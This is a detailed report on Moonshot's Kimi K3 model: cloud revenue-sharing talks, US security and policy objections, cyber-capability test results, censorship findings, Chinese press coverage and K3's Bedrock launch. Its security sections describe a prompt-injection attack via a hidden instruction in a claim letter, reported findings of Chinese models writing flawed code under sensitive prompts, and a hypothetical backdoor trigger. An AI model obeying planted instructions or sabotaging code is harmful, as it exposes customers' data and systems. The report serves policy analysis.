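Reuters reported, without giving details, that some smaller clouds had already signed similar deals with Moonshot. Paddy Srinivasan, chief executive of the American cloud company DigitalOcean, confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot but would not discuss its terms, according to Deccan Chronicle. He said hosts pay developers of open-weight models for help running them efficiently and for early access to the next version. Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, declined to discuss the company's commercial arrangements with Moonshot.

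These agreements made it easier for Moonshot to ask the three clouds for a share of revenue, but harder to offer them a much lower rate than the smaller hosts pay. If DigitalOcean paid 30% and Amazon paid 10%, Amazon could charge less for K3 and take DigitalOcean's customers. Amazon could still argue for a lower rate because it would bring Moonshot far more sales. Nobody has published the rates the smaller hosts pay.

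Reuters mentioned Moonshot's revenue-sharing agreement with Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, alongside the deals with smaller clouds. The agreement is of limited use as a precedent because at least some of the money seems to go from Moonshot to Chinasoft, as a commission does. Chinasoft adapts Kimi for companies in industries such as energy and receives part of the revenue from the tokens they use. Chinasoft International's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) calls the agreement the "Moon Landing Project" and connects it with work to increase customers' token use. Chinasoft also launched a platform that distributes AI models, so it may owe Moonshot money on other sales. It did not disclose a percentage for payments in either direction.

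Alibaba, one of Moonshot's investors, was planning terms much closer to Moonshot's. It would ask major users of its Qwen3.8-Max model for a share of the revenue they earned from it, two people familiar with the plan said in the story that Deccan Chronicle carried. The rate was still under discussion. Until then, Alibaba had charged for models on its own cloud but let customers run most of its open models elsewhere for free. By 26 August, Reuters reported that Alibaba was seeking revenue-sharing agreements. If Alibaba succeeded, a cloud company that rejected Moonshot's terms could no longer expect free use of Alibaba's best open model, though it could still host Kimi K2 and other earlier models without paying a share.

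## August and September 2026: security and policy objections in the United States

American critics of Chinese AI had four main worries about putting K3 on the three clouds. They feared that customers' data might reach China, and that K3 itself might write insecure code, help hackers or repeat propaganda. They also worried that a deal would bring money and customers to a company that the White House had accused of theft in July, and that American businesses might come to depend on a Chinese supplier.

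Each worry needs its own remedy. Keeping an insurer's letters on AWS and away from Moonshot would not make K3's code any safer, and Amazon would still be paying Moonshot even if K3 did well on a safety test.

### Customer data

If Amazon ran K3 on Bedrock for the insurer with 10,000 claim letters a day, the letters would go to Amazon's machines and Moonshot would not be involved. The weights are only numbers and cannot open a network connection. The software that runs them can, but Amazon controls that software. Amazon would still have to check any code that Moonshot published with the model.

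AWS promises never to share Bedrock customers' inputs and outputs with model developers or use them to train base models. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, it keeps each developer's models in a separate account that the developer cannot enter. AWS's *Generative AI data protection with Amazon Bedrock* says developers can put their model files in a storage folder but cannot see prompts or customers' own versions of a model.

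Amazon has made an exception to this rule for Anthropic, an American company. When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, customers could use it only if they agreed to share their prompts and its answers with Anthropic. Anthropic could keep them for 30 days and have people review them, according to *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, by the security research firm Securosis. AWS warned at the time that the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic said on its support pages that the data would stay in AWS.

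Amazon later took over the reviewing. AWS's *Data retention* now says that Bedrock "does not share your content with model providers today". The word "today" allows for another exception, and "data access" was reportedly one of the unresolved issues in the talks with Moonshot. But AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists only OpenAI and Anthropic models as ones whose traffic AWS stores to detect abuse. The insurer can also set its account to zero retention, and Bedrock will then block any model that requires more.

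Some critics of Chinese models accept that local hosting keeps data from flowing to China. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August essay by a former State Department official who led the department's AI diplomacy, concedes this for open-weight models, which can run entirely on American hardware. The essay still warns that Chinese systems may process millions of fragments of American companies' code each day, because two American programming tools, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated Zhipu's models. China does not receive that code if an American company runs the models.

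The worry is much stronger for Moonshot's own apps and API, because Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. Agents add to the worry because a user who connects one to a service such as Google Docs gives the agent's host a way into the documents as well as the chat. *Kimi Claw*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the risks of "always on" agents hosted in China. The Kimi Claw agent builds on OpenClaw, free software that turns a model into an agent and can connect it to such services.

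An agent can leak data even when an American company runs it. If the insurer lets K3 read letters and send email, a fraudster could hide an instruction in a letter telling the model to forward other customers' files. This attack, called prompt injection, can also work on American models. AWS's promise covers only what Amazon does with the data, so the insurer would have to limit what K3 can send and to whom.

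### Tests of K3's hacking skills

The most detailed government test of K3 measured how much the model could help an attacker. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted.

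One of these, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into a working attack. The model earns credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program or reading its memory. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such tasks. But K3 never reached the last and most dangerous step, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best American models reached on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

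The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. Real networks would usually be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

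K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. But the results do not show how its safeguards compare with American ones, because the institutes switched off the safeguards that the public versions of the American closed models have, in order to measure those models' full ability.

These results are a stronger argument against publishing K3's weights than against hosting it. A hacker can download the weights, rent eight chips and remove the safeguards whether or not Amazon hosts the model. Hosting would make K3 easier to reach, since a hacker could buy a few dollars' worth of tokens without renting a server. But Amazon automatically checks Bedrock traffic for abuse and can suspend a customer's account, and no one does either for a copy on a hacker's own machines.

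### Censorship and insecure code

The insurer has more reason to care about how K3 treats ordinary requests. The joint assessment did not cover this, so the best government evidence comes from an earlier Kimi model. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. On average, the answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and the model showed very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic.

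A 7% score matters more to a publisher of school history lessons than to an insurer, whose claims rarely involve Tiananmen Square or Taiwan. The 26% figure matters to anyone serving Chinese readers. Hosting the model locally does not change these answers, because they come from its training.

The Just Security essay says CAISI has found that such alignment deepens with every new Chinese model. The Kimi result does not fit this claim well, because K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as a DeepSeek model from six months earlier, which was the most censored model CAISI had tested.

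Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026) that insecure code would be harder to notice. He told the council's president that AI was becoming the main source of the world's software and that Chinese models might put weaknesses into code for American cars, robots and routers. He cited evidence that Chinese models do this more often when they appear to be working for US government employees, but did not name the study or the models.

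Just Security reports that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned a subject the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If 20% of the model's programs normally had such flaws, for example, the share could rise to as much as 30%. This could be a side effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects, so the finding does not show that anyone at DeepSeek intended it.

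Results for one Chinese developer's models also cannot safely be applied to another's, such as K3. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models. But when CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it found the model potentially more resistant to such hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models.

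Defenders of open models reply that anyone can inspect the weights and train unwanted behaviour out of them. McGuire answered that nobody could tell whether the retraining had worked, because inspecting the weights does not show how a model will behave. Suppose a model writes safe code except when a request mentions a particular defence contractor. A tester could run a million ordinary requests without finding the flaw, and retraining on such requests might not remove it.

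McGuire is right about this limit, but it applies to American models too, and customers cannot even examine the weights of Claude or GPT. Chinese models differ because Beijing might press a developer to add such a trigger. Neither government assessment of a Kimi model looked for one. Until somebody does, it seems reasonable to judge the risk by what the model is used for. A wrong summary of a claim letter is a nuisance that the insurer's staff may catch, but a hidden flaw in a power station's software could do serious damage.

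A cloud company can add its own protection around a model. Amazon's Guardrails, for example, checks prompts and answers and blocks the ones a customer does not want. It could stop K3 from answering political questions in an insurance chatbot, but such a filter is unlikely to catch a subtle mistake in a thousand lines of code.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have said little about testing the Chinese models they offer. According to Just Security, only Microsoft has publicly claimed to have tested a specific one, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly. That would apply to K3, which Fireworks runs on Azure, but apparently not to the earlier Kimi models that Microsoft sold itself.

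### Money and reach

On the day Reuters reported the talks, VOA Chinese (2026), part of the US government broadcaster Voice of America, described a new national security worry that large American technology companies might be giving distribution, computing power and revenue to a Chinese company that American officials were scrutinizing.

McGuire had made a fuller version of this argument about four weeks earlier. K3 needs advanced AI chips, and American companies make almost all of them. In his view China was becoming more reliant on American technology, and Washington should use that. It probably could not stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, but it could make it harder for them to do the rest of their training or to sell the result around the world. He wanted the Commerce Department to issue three sets of rules:

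- American businesses could not support or buy from Chinese developers' own APIs.
- American cloud companies could not host Chinese models and serve them to customers.
- Nobody anywhere could use American AI chips to run Chinese models.

The second rule would block the deal Moonshot wanted. It might not cover Google's 27 July instructions for customers running K3 on rented machines, but the third rule would. McGuire did not want to punish individuals who download a Chinese model. He predicted to Froman that within a year the United States would ban Chinese models or stop American cloud companies from serving them.

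The amounts involved were modest at first. Moonshot would earn $210 million a year from $700 million of cloud sales, about a tenth of what it reportedly raised from investors in May. That money would rent about 1,700 B300 chips for a year at AWS's reserved rate of $14.04 an hour, which would be useful because Moonshot was short of computing power.

Some customers would buy K3 elsewhere after a ban, as its opponents could point out, but probably too few to make up Moonshot's loss. In the earlier example, Moonshot kept $40 from $100 of its own sales after paying $60 for chips, compared with $30 from $100 of Amazon's sales. Three quarters of Amazon's K3 customers would have to move to Moonshot for it to earn as much as before. If its chips cost only $20 per $100 of sales, 38% would be enough. Many large companies would not send their data to Beijing at all, and Moonshot was already short of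 capacity.

A ban on American hosting would therefore probably cost Moonshot money, but the customers who moved to its API would start sending it their data. The US government could block the payment and still allow the hosting, but the K3 licence would make that hard to do with Treasury sanctions.

### The advisory of 8 September

A joint advisory from three American security agencies soon gave critics of the deal more support. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu). The agencies alleged that the six companies had together extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely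 with Chinese government awareness".

They said Moonshot's campaign dated back to at least mid-2025. They wrote that Moonshot had taken "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3 and data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train K2. They listed 18 American models that Moonshot had used to improve its models' programming, mathematics and later-stage training. The list is a little padded. It includes OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, and appears to count one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname.

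The agencies also said the companies avoided detection by buying access through "transfer stations", unofficial resellers that hide the user's identity, and by spreading requests across developers' own APIs, cloud providers and marketplaces. If one route closed, the companies' software switched to another. MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

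This account was far more specific than the White House's July post. Its emphasis on later-stage training fits the short gap between the releases of Fable 5 and K3. But the agencies relied partly on industry disclosures, so their account may not be fully independent of Anthropic's. SecureWorld noted that the agencies offered no direct evidence that the Chinese government had directed the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* pointed out that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits for allegedly training on other people's work without permission.

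The agencies recommended that American AI companies do three things:

- Watch for signs of distillation, such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum use.
- Subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training.
- Share information about suspicious activity with other developers, cloud platforms and marketplaces.

Changing answers could hurt honest customers. Under this advice, Anthropic might give a suspected distiller a correct answer with less of the reasoning behind it, without telling the customer. An insurer that opens an account and immediately starts sending 10,000 similar letters a day could look much like a distiller. SecureWorld reported that the agencies also did not specify who would organise information sharing between competitors, or what legal protection those competitors would have.

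None of the three recommendations concerns hosting Chinese models. They mention cloud companies only as routes through which Chinese developers reach American models and as partners in catching those developers. Amazon could apply all the advice to Claude and still sell K3. But an American company that signed with Moonshot after 8 September would know that three security agencies had accused Moonshot of building K3 partly on stolen work. K3's licence gives hosts no warranty against such claims.

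### Dependence on a Chinese supplier

CNAS argued in June that widespread use of Chinese AI gives the Communist Party leverage and builds its ideology and security weaknesses into other countries' systems, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". It attributed the models' spread to their open weights and low prices. The Just Security essay, by the same author, adds that Chinese models are displacing American open-model developers. If those developers gave up, American companies that wanted an open model would have few alternatives to Chinese ones.

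K3 creates less dependence than most foreign technology because Moonshot cannot switch off a copy that Amazon or the insurer already has. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made a similar point about foreign customers worried about relying on American AI. He said Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses, especially open-source ones, which carried "relatively little risk".

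But models become outdated quickly, and a company that relies on Kimi will want the next version. Moonshot let cloud companies use K2 for free and then required an agreement for K3. It could ask for more next time, or stop publishing weights. Beijing could also forbid Moonshot to release a model abroad.

How much this matters depends on how hard it is for a customer to switch models. The insurer could switch from K3 to another model on Bedrock by changing a few settings and checking a sample of summaries. Harvey, which trained its legal model on top of K3, would have to repeat that training on a different base model. A cloud catalogue with many models makes switching easier, so managed hosting may make customers like the insurer less dependent on Moonshot, even as it brings Moonshot more of them.

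Harvey would need a good American open-weight model to move to, and testing K3 or keeping data in the United States would not help it much. In July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) called the American alternatives "limited at best". One person familiar with the government's discussions described an effort to encourage more of them.

### The case for allowing hosting

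In a July letter, 25 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, Froman noted. They argued that restrictions would push innovation abroad. Microsoft and Google had a direct interest, since both were later in talks with Moonshot. Just Security observed that the letter did not mention China, so it defended open models in general and did not address whether anyone should pay Moonshot.

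David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused the leading developers of closed models of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, those developers or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had never advocated such a ban, and OpenAI had signed the letter.

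For businesses, the simpler arguments were cost and control. Uko noted that companies could cut costs and keep their data in-house by running a Chinese model themselves. Managed hosting gives small companies most of the same control without running their own servers. It also makes K3 easier to regulate, because the Commerce Department can tell three cloud companies what to test or monitor but has little hope of finding every private copy.

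The administration had considered using that power in 2025. A draft executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, Axios reported. Amazon could promise to protect its own machines, but no one can guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws. The order might therefore have driven Chinese models off the clouds without banning them. Commerce also circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models, and the NSA and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese AI labs. Officials who didn't want regulation to slow innovation stopped all of these efforts.

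Some of those officials had left by July 2026, and national security hawks had gained influence. But the White House's new framework for testing models before release stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models already released. Restrictions on Chinese models were still being negotiated separately in early August, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

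### The proposal to test models on the clouds

CNAS proposed a course between a ban and doing nothing. It said the Commerce Department should set out best practices for security testing by cloud companies that run models from "untrusted third parties". It said the department should also publish its own assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release.

The August essay in Just Security describes a system in which NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, would define tests for a model's resistance to malicious instructions, for backdoors and for alignment with a foreign adversary, and would set a limit for each. The same tests would apply to American and foreign models. NIST cannot make its guidelines binding, but customers and auditors might expect cloud companies to follow them, and the government could later require them in its contracts. This is how NIST's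 rules for protecting sensitive government information became a condition for defence contractors. The essay estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing programme.

Under such a system Amazon would test K3 before listing it and publish the results. If they showed that K3 resisted hidden instructions in, say, 95% of attempts, the insurer could let it summarise letters but not send email. A bank comparing Amazon with Google could choose the one that tested more thoroughly.

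The essay predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. That prediction is too confident for K3, since the joint government assessment measured its hacking ability and safeguards against misuse but not its resistance to hijacking or its political bias. The 72-hour target may also leave too little time to find much. British and American testers took a week to publish results for K3 on a narrow set of cyber tasks, and a search for hidden triggers would take far longer.

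The essay proposed that Commerce use its powers over foreign technology to restrict the models if tests showed serious risks. The department could name a single developer, as it did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, or write a rule for a whole category, as it did in January 2025 for connected cars with Chinese technology. A category rule could keep Chinese models out of power stations and military suppliers while allowing an insurer to use them for letters. The essay opposed an immediate ban because it could not recall weights already downloaded and, without published evidence, would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

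## August and September 2026: how Chinese state media and Chinese business presented the talks

The state newspaper Global Times presented the talks as a sign that American companies disagreed with Washington about Chinese AI. Chinese business writers worked from the same Reuters story but wrote mostly about how much money Moonshot could get from the clouds and how the talks might help it list in Hong Kong. Several doubted that Moonshot would get 30%.

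### The Global Times article

Global Times published *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* (2026) on the evening of 31 August, five days after the Reuters story. In the full headline, it attributed to experts the view that the talks were "exposing rift between Washington narrative and market reality". People's Daily Online republished the article the next morning under the same headline. Global Times belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, so republishing the article brought it more readers without adding independent support.

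The article named two experts. Tian Feng used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Washington put on the Entity List in 2019. Liu Gang is chief economist at the Chinese Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, a state-backed policy institute. Global Times quoted nobody who disagreed with them. It attributed some of its strongest claims to unnamed "analysts", including the claim that the American accusations were groundless and meant to protect the high prices of closed American models.

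Tian argued that a revenue share, unlike a one-time licence fee, gives a cloud company and a developer a lasting common interest. Both do benefit from selling more at a given price, but their interests can conflict over what that price should be. In the earlier example, with $60 of serving costs and a 30% share, the cloud company keeps $10 of every $100 in K3 sales. If a 20% price cut doubles the number of tokens sold, revenue rises to $160 and Moonshot's share to $48. But serving costs rise to $120, so the cloud company loses $8.

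Tian also said that a deal would be the first time a Chinese language model entered mainstream American commercial channels "as a rule-setter". Chinese models had been in those channels since Amazon began selling DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, so the claim depends on the phrase "as a rule-setter". The phrase describes the K3 licence fairly well, since Moonshot decided that large hosts would need an agreement. It is less convincing as a description of the deal, because the main terms were still unsettled and the clouds might end up setting most of them. Smaller American hosts had also already accepted Moonshot's terms, including Together AI, which announced its partnership in July.

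Tian's other "first" was that the American market would vote on the cost performance of Chinese models "through real procurement". American companies had already been doing this for more than a year. Microsoft was selling Kimi K2 Thinking by the token in December 2025, and Ramp's customers were paying for platforms that run Chinese models well before the talks. An agreement with Amazon would show that Amazon expected customers for K3, which is weaker evidence than actual purchases. By 31 August, none of the three cloud companies had reached an agreement.

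Liu went further, saying that because the clouds screen models very strictly, their willingness to negotiate a revenue share proved K3's "irreplaceable value". But K3's licence required the clouds to negotiate before hosting it, which Kimi K2's had not, so the talks partly reflect a change in Moonshot's terms. The clouds also sold many other models that could do much of what K3 could.

### What Global Times kept, added and left out

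Global Times reported most of the Reuters story accurately. On 26 August, the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网) published a summary, *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026), that follows Reuters more closely and makes Global Times's omissions easier to see.

| Point in the Reuters story | Treatment in Global Times |
|---|---|
| Moonshot wanted up to 30% of revenue | Kept |
| Talks were early and might fail | Kept, in the third paragraph |
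| K3 did well in outside tests | Kept |
| Revenue split, data access and auditing were unresolved | Kept, but after the experts' praise |
| Bessent's blacklist threat and the accusations of theft | Kept, but late, and followed by the word "groundless" |
| K3 is very expensive for customers to run themselves | Left out |
| Smaller clouds and Chinasoft had made similar deals | Left out |
| Moonshot was preparing for a Hong Kong listing | Left out |

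Global Times added the two experts, the supposed rift, an appeal by nearly 200 American start-ups against cutting off access to Chinese open models, and remarks by Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian. Lin made the remarks in July, before Reuters reported the talks, in response to the American accusations.

The Global Times article doesn't mention the blacklist threat or the accusations until the fifteenth of its 21 paragraphs. The Next Web had put the threat in its subheading. The threat was one of the main facts about the deal, because a company that signed with Moonshot might have found its payments blocked within months.

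Without the listing, readers also miss why Moonshot would want investors to know that it was talking to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and the talks look more like a simple response to demand. The omission of the smaller deals is odder, because they would have supported Tian's case that American companies were willing to accept a Chinese developer's terms.

Other Chinese coverage did not share this slant. 凤凰网 included the accusations, the running costs and the listing. A short item by Internet Info Agency (2026) gave only the terms and the disagreements, but it omitted "up to" and so reported Moonshot's maximum as a flat 30%.

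### Whether demand for K3 counts against American policy

American technology companies did disagree with parts of their government, as their July letter on open-weight models showed. Global Times concluded from this disagreement that Washington was wrong, but the talks do not support that inference.

At list price, the insurer with the claim letters would pay about half as much for K3 as for the same tokens from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a good reason to try K3. But the prices would be the same whether or not Moonshot had trained the model on Claude's answers, so the insurer's interest isn't evidence for or against the accusation. If the accusation is true, distillation may be part of the reason K3 is good value.

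Demand is also a poor measure of the security risks. The insurer gets the whole saving, but if the critics are right, much of the harm would fall on other people, such as those who depend on infrastructure with flawed code or who face a better-funded Chinese AI industry. The government can therefore have a reason to object even if customers are being reasonable in choosing K3.

Demand does show that a ban would hurt American companies. China's Commerce Ministry had made this point on 27 July, citing American businesses that feared for their competitiveness, according to MLex's *China warns US against sanctions on Chinese AI companies over model distillation* (2026). This is a decent argument against a ban, but it doesn't make the accusations groundless. Global Times didn't separate the question of whether a ban is wise from the question of whether the accusations have any basis.

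Global Times also praised K3's low price and the revenue share together, although a host that has to pay the share has a reason to charge more. Moonshot did not present K3 mainly as a cheap model. *Kimi首次回应K3外界关切* (2026), Shanghai Securities News' report on the company's 21 July press briefing, has a subheading to the effect that open source does not mean low price.

### Chinese doubts about the 30%

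China Newsweek's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026) raised the commercial question directly. The title means roughly that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, wants to settle accounts with the American giants. The magazine belongs to the state-run China News Service, so state ownership alone does not explain Global Times' tone.

Its main source was Guo Tao, an angel investor, who thought 30% was high for the industry and more likely Moonshot's upper limit than the final figure. He said it would be extremely hard to get because the cloud companies had the chips, the customers and many other models to sell. Much would also depend on whether Moonshot took its percentage before or after the cloud companies deducted their costs.

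China Newsweek saw a reason for the clouds to pay something. It compared Bedrock and its rivals to supermarkets for models. A customer who finds every model it wants in one place has less reason to leave, and keeps buying storage, databases and security there. Amazon could therefore accept a thin profit on K3 if the model kept the insurer's other business on AWS. But the comparison also supports Guo's case, because a supermarket can usually do without any one brand.

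The technology site Zimubang asked in *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026) why a developer that had already published its model's weights should get up to 30% of the revenue Microsoft, Amazon or Google made from the model. It said that a host can earn money by running an open model efficiently, and an application company can earn more by building a product on it, but the developer that paid for the training gets nothing from either. Zimubang thought Moonshot's chances of changing this depended on how many customers K3 brought to the clouds.

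Zimubang had drawn the same contrast as Global Times, writing that Moonshot was sitting at two American tables, one where officials discussed restricting it and one where companies discussed business. But it did not conclude that the officials were wrong, and it warned that it was too early to say whether the talks would succeed.

*Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, published by Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, described the proposed payments as royalties on a model. If outside clouds sold $1 billion of Kimi services a year, a 20% share would bring Moonshot $200 million and a 30% share $300 million. But the article called 30% the most a developer could ask while its model was ahead, and added that within a few months another open model might perform as well, cost less to run and have a looser licence.

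The article's comparison of licences gives that warning some force. A cloud company as large as Amazon would face these conditions before selling each model:

| Developer and model | Condition for a very large cloud company |
|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | A separate agreement |
| Alibaba, under its new Qwen licence | A separate commercial licence |
| MiniMax | Written permission |
| Zhipu, GLM-5.3 | A security review by Zhipu, if group revenue exceeds $10 billion a year |
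| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | No agreement or payment |
| Tencent, Hy4 preview | No agreement or payment |
| StepFun, Step 3.7 Flash | No agreement or payment |

Tencent has interests on both sides of this question, as an investor in Moonshot and as the developer of a competing model that cloud companies can host for free. But the licences are public, and they show that Amazon had alternatives to paying for K3. How well those alternatives worked depended on the customer. The insurer could probably summarise letters with a weaker model, but a company using K3 for long programming tasks might lose more by switching.

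None of these writers objected in principle to charging for open weights. Guo thought it fair for small users to pay little or nothing and for large hosts to give something back to the developer. The doubts were about whether Moonshot had enough bargaining power to collect payment.

### The listing as a motive

The columnist Niu Jinpeng, writing for TMTPost on 2 September, was the most enthusiastic. The title of Niu's column, *微软、谷歌、亚马逊三大云巨头，现在要给Kimi交模型税了！* (2026), said that the three clouds now had to pay Kimi a "model tax", but Niu wrote in the column that nobody knew whether they would sign.

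Niu compared Moonshot's plan to Google's with Android. Google gave phone makers the operating system for free and set conditions for those who wanted its own apps and services. The comparison overstates Moonshot's leverage. Phone makers could get Google's app store only from Google, and they needed it for as long as they sold phones. A host that already has K3's weights needs Moonshot's permission but no continuing service, and it can replace K3 when a better open model comes out.

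Niu also misread the licence's $20 million threshold, writing that the cloud companies would soon pass it once they began selling K3. The threshold applies to a corporate group's total revenue, so all three were already far above it.

The column is more persuasive about timing. According to Niu, Moonshot closed a funding round of more than $3.5 billion in July at a valuation of $35 billion, after investors offered three times what it had planned to raise. In August it began another round, its last before the listing, at a target valuation of $50 billion. Niu thought growth in China alone could not justify that valuation, and that talks with the three largest American clouds gave Moonshot a story about global growth to tell investors, regardless of the outcome. In Niu's view, even one deal at 15% would matter more as a symbol than for the money.

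The figures are consistent with this reading. An extra $200 million a year is only 0.4% of $50 billion, so investors paying that price would be betting on growth far beyond the first cloud deals. But the motive doesn't show who disclosed the talks, and Moonshot also had an ordinary reason to want the talks, since it was short of chips and the clouds had them.

Niu was less consistent about who held the advantage. He first wrote that Moonshot did, because customers were asking for K3 and no cloud company wanted a competitor to be the only one offering it. He then listed what the cloud companies could do: promote other open models, rely on their own or their partners' models, or use the risk of American regulation to push the price down. He wrote that they would lose little if the talks failed. That is close to Guo's view, and it makes "tax" a strange word for the payment, because a cloud company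 could avoid it by not selling K3.

### Official statements and Beijing's own limits on exports

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the American accusations in July and September. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the July statement the first direct government response to the accusation about K3. On 9 September, the day after the American security agencies published their advisory, the ministry said that China's open-source models were open to companies everywhere, including American ones. It also said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the September statement but does not mention the cloud talks.

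Earlier in the summer, the same ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, three people told Reuters. The Straits Times published the Reuters report, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), on 8 July. Two of the three people said the discussions covered open models as well as closed ones. Officials had not decided how far the limits would go, and two sources said they might apply only to future models. Moonshot launched K3 eight days after the article appeared.

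The day after that launch, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted that Xi next spoke about managing risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese policy has long demanded both development and security, and Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them for open models, although some observers thought Xi's support for open source had settled the question.

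On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covered the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempted technology already released as open source. Exporters had to register certain transfers immediately, while the public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

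*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises an explanation of the draft by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. A large model would reach the thresholds if it had more than 2 trillion parameters, used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. The draft would also restrict any model trained on what China classes as "important data", and ban exports of models trained on "core data".

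K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it is over the size limit, but the exemption for released technology would probably cover it because Moonshot had published the weights in July. The exemption would not cover the transfer of a future Kimi model if Moonshot gave Amazon the weights before publishing them, so that Bedrock could offer the model on its first day. DigitalOcean's chief executive said early access was one of the things hosts pay developers for.

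Beijing and American customers would therefore want a Chinese model to run in different places. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explained that Beijing mainly wanted oversight of technology that companies transfer abroad or install on foreign servers. The insurer's letters would be safer with K3 on Amazon's servers, but the draft was less strict about Moonshot's own API. According to the CCTV-linked account, two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed the new registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October.

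## September 2026: K3 appears on Amazon Bedrock, and where Microsoft and Google stood

Amazon began selling K3 by the token on Bedrock in the week before 21 September 2026, so the insurer with 10,000 claim letters a day no longer had to rent an eight-chip server to use K3 on AWS. On 21 September, two Chinese business outlets reported that the revenue sharing Moonshot had been seeking was in effect. AWS did not mention any payment to Moonshot when it announced the model.

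### Amazon's announcement

AWS announced K3 in its weekly news roundup of Monday 21 September, which Releasebot's *Amazon Web Services Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. The roundup listed K3 among the previous week's launches, so customers probably got access between 14 and 20 September. AWS described the model as "generally available", meaning it was a full commercial service rather than a trial.

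The announcement was easy to miss. K3 was the third of six launches, after a recruitment tool and a new version of Amazon's Java software. The headline, which also appears on the AWS news blog (AWS, 2026), included those two products and a mobile app but not K3, whereas Claude Opus 5 had made the headline in July.

AWS recommended K3 for long programming sessions, analysing several documents at once and extended work by agents. It attributed its claims about K3's size and efficiency to Moonshot and mentioned no tests of its own.

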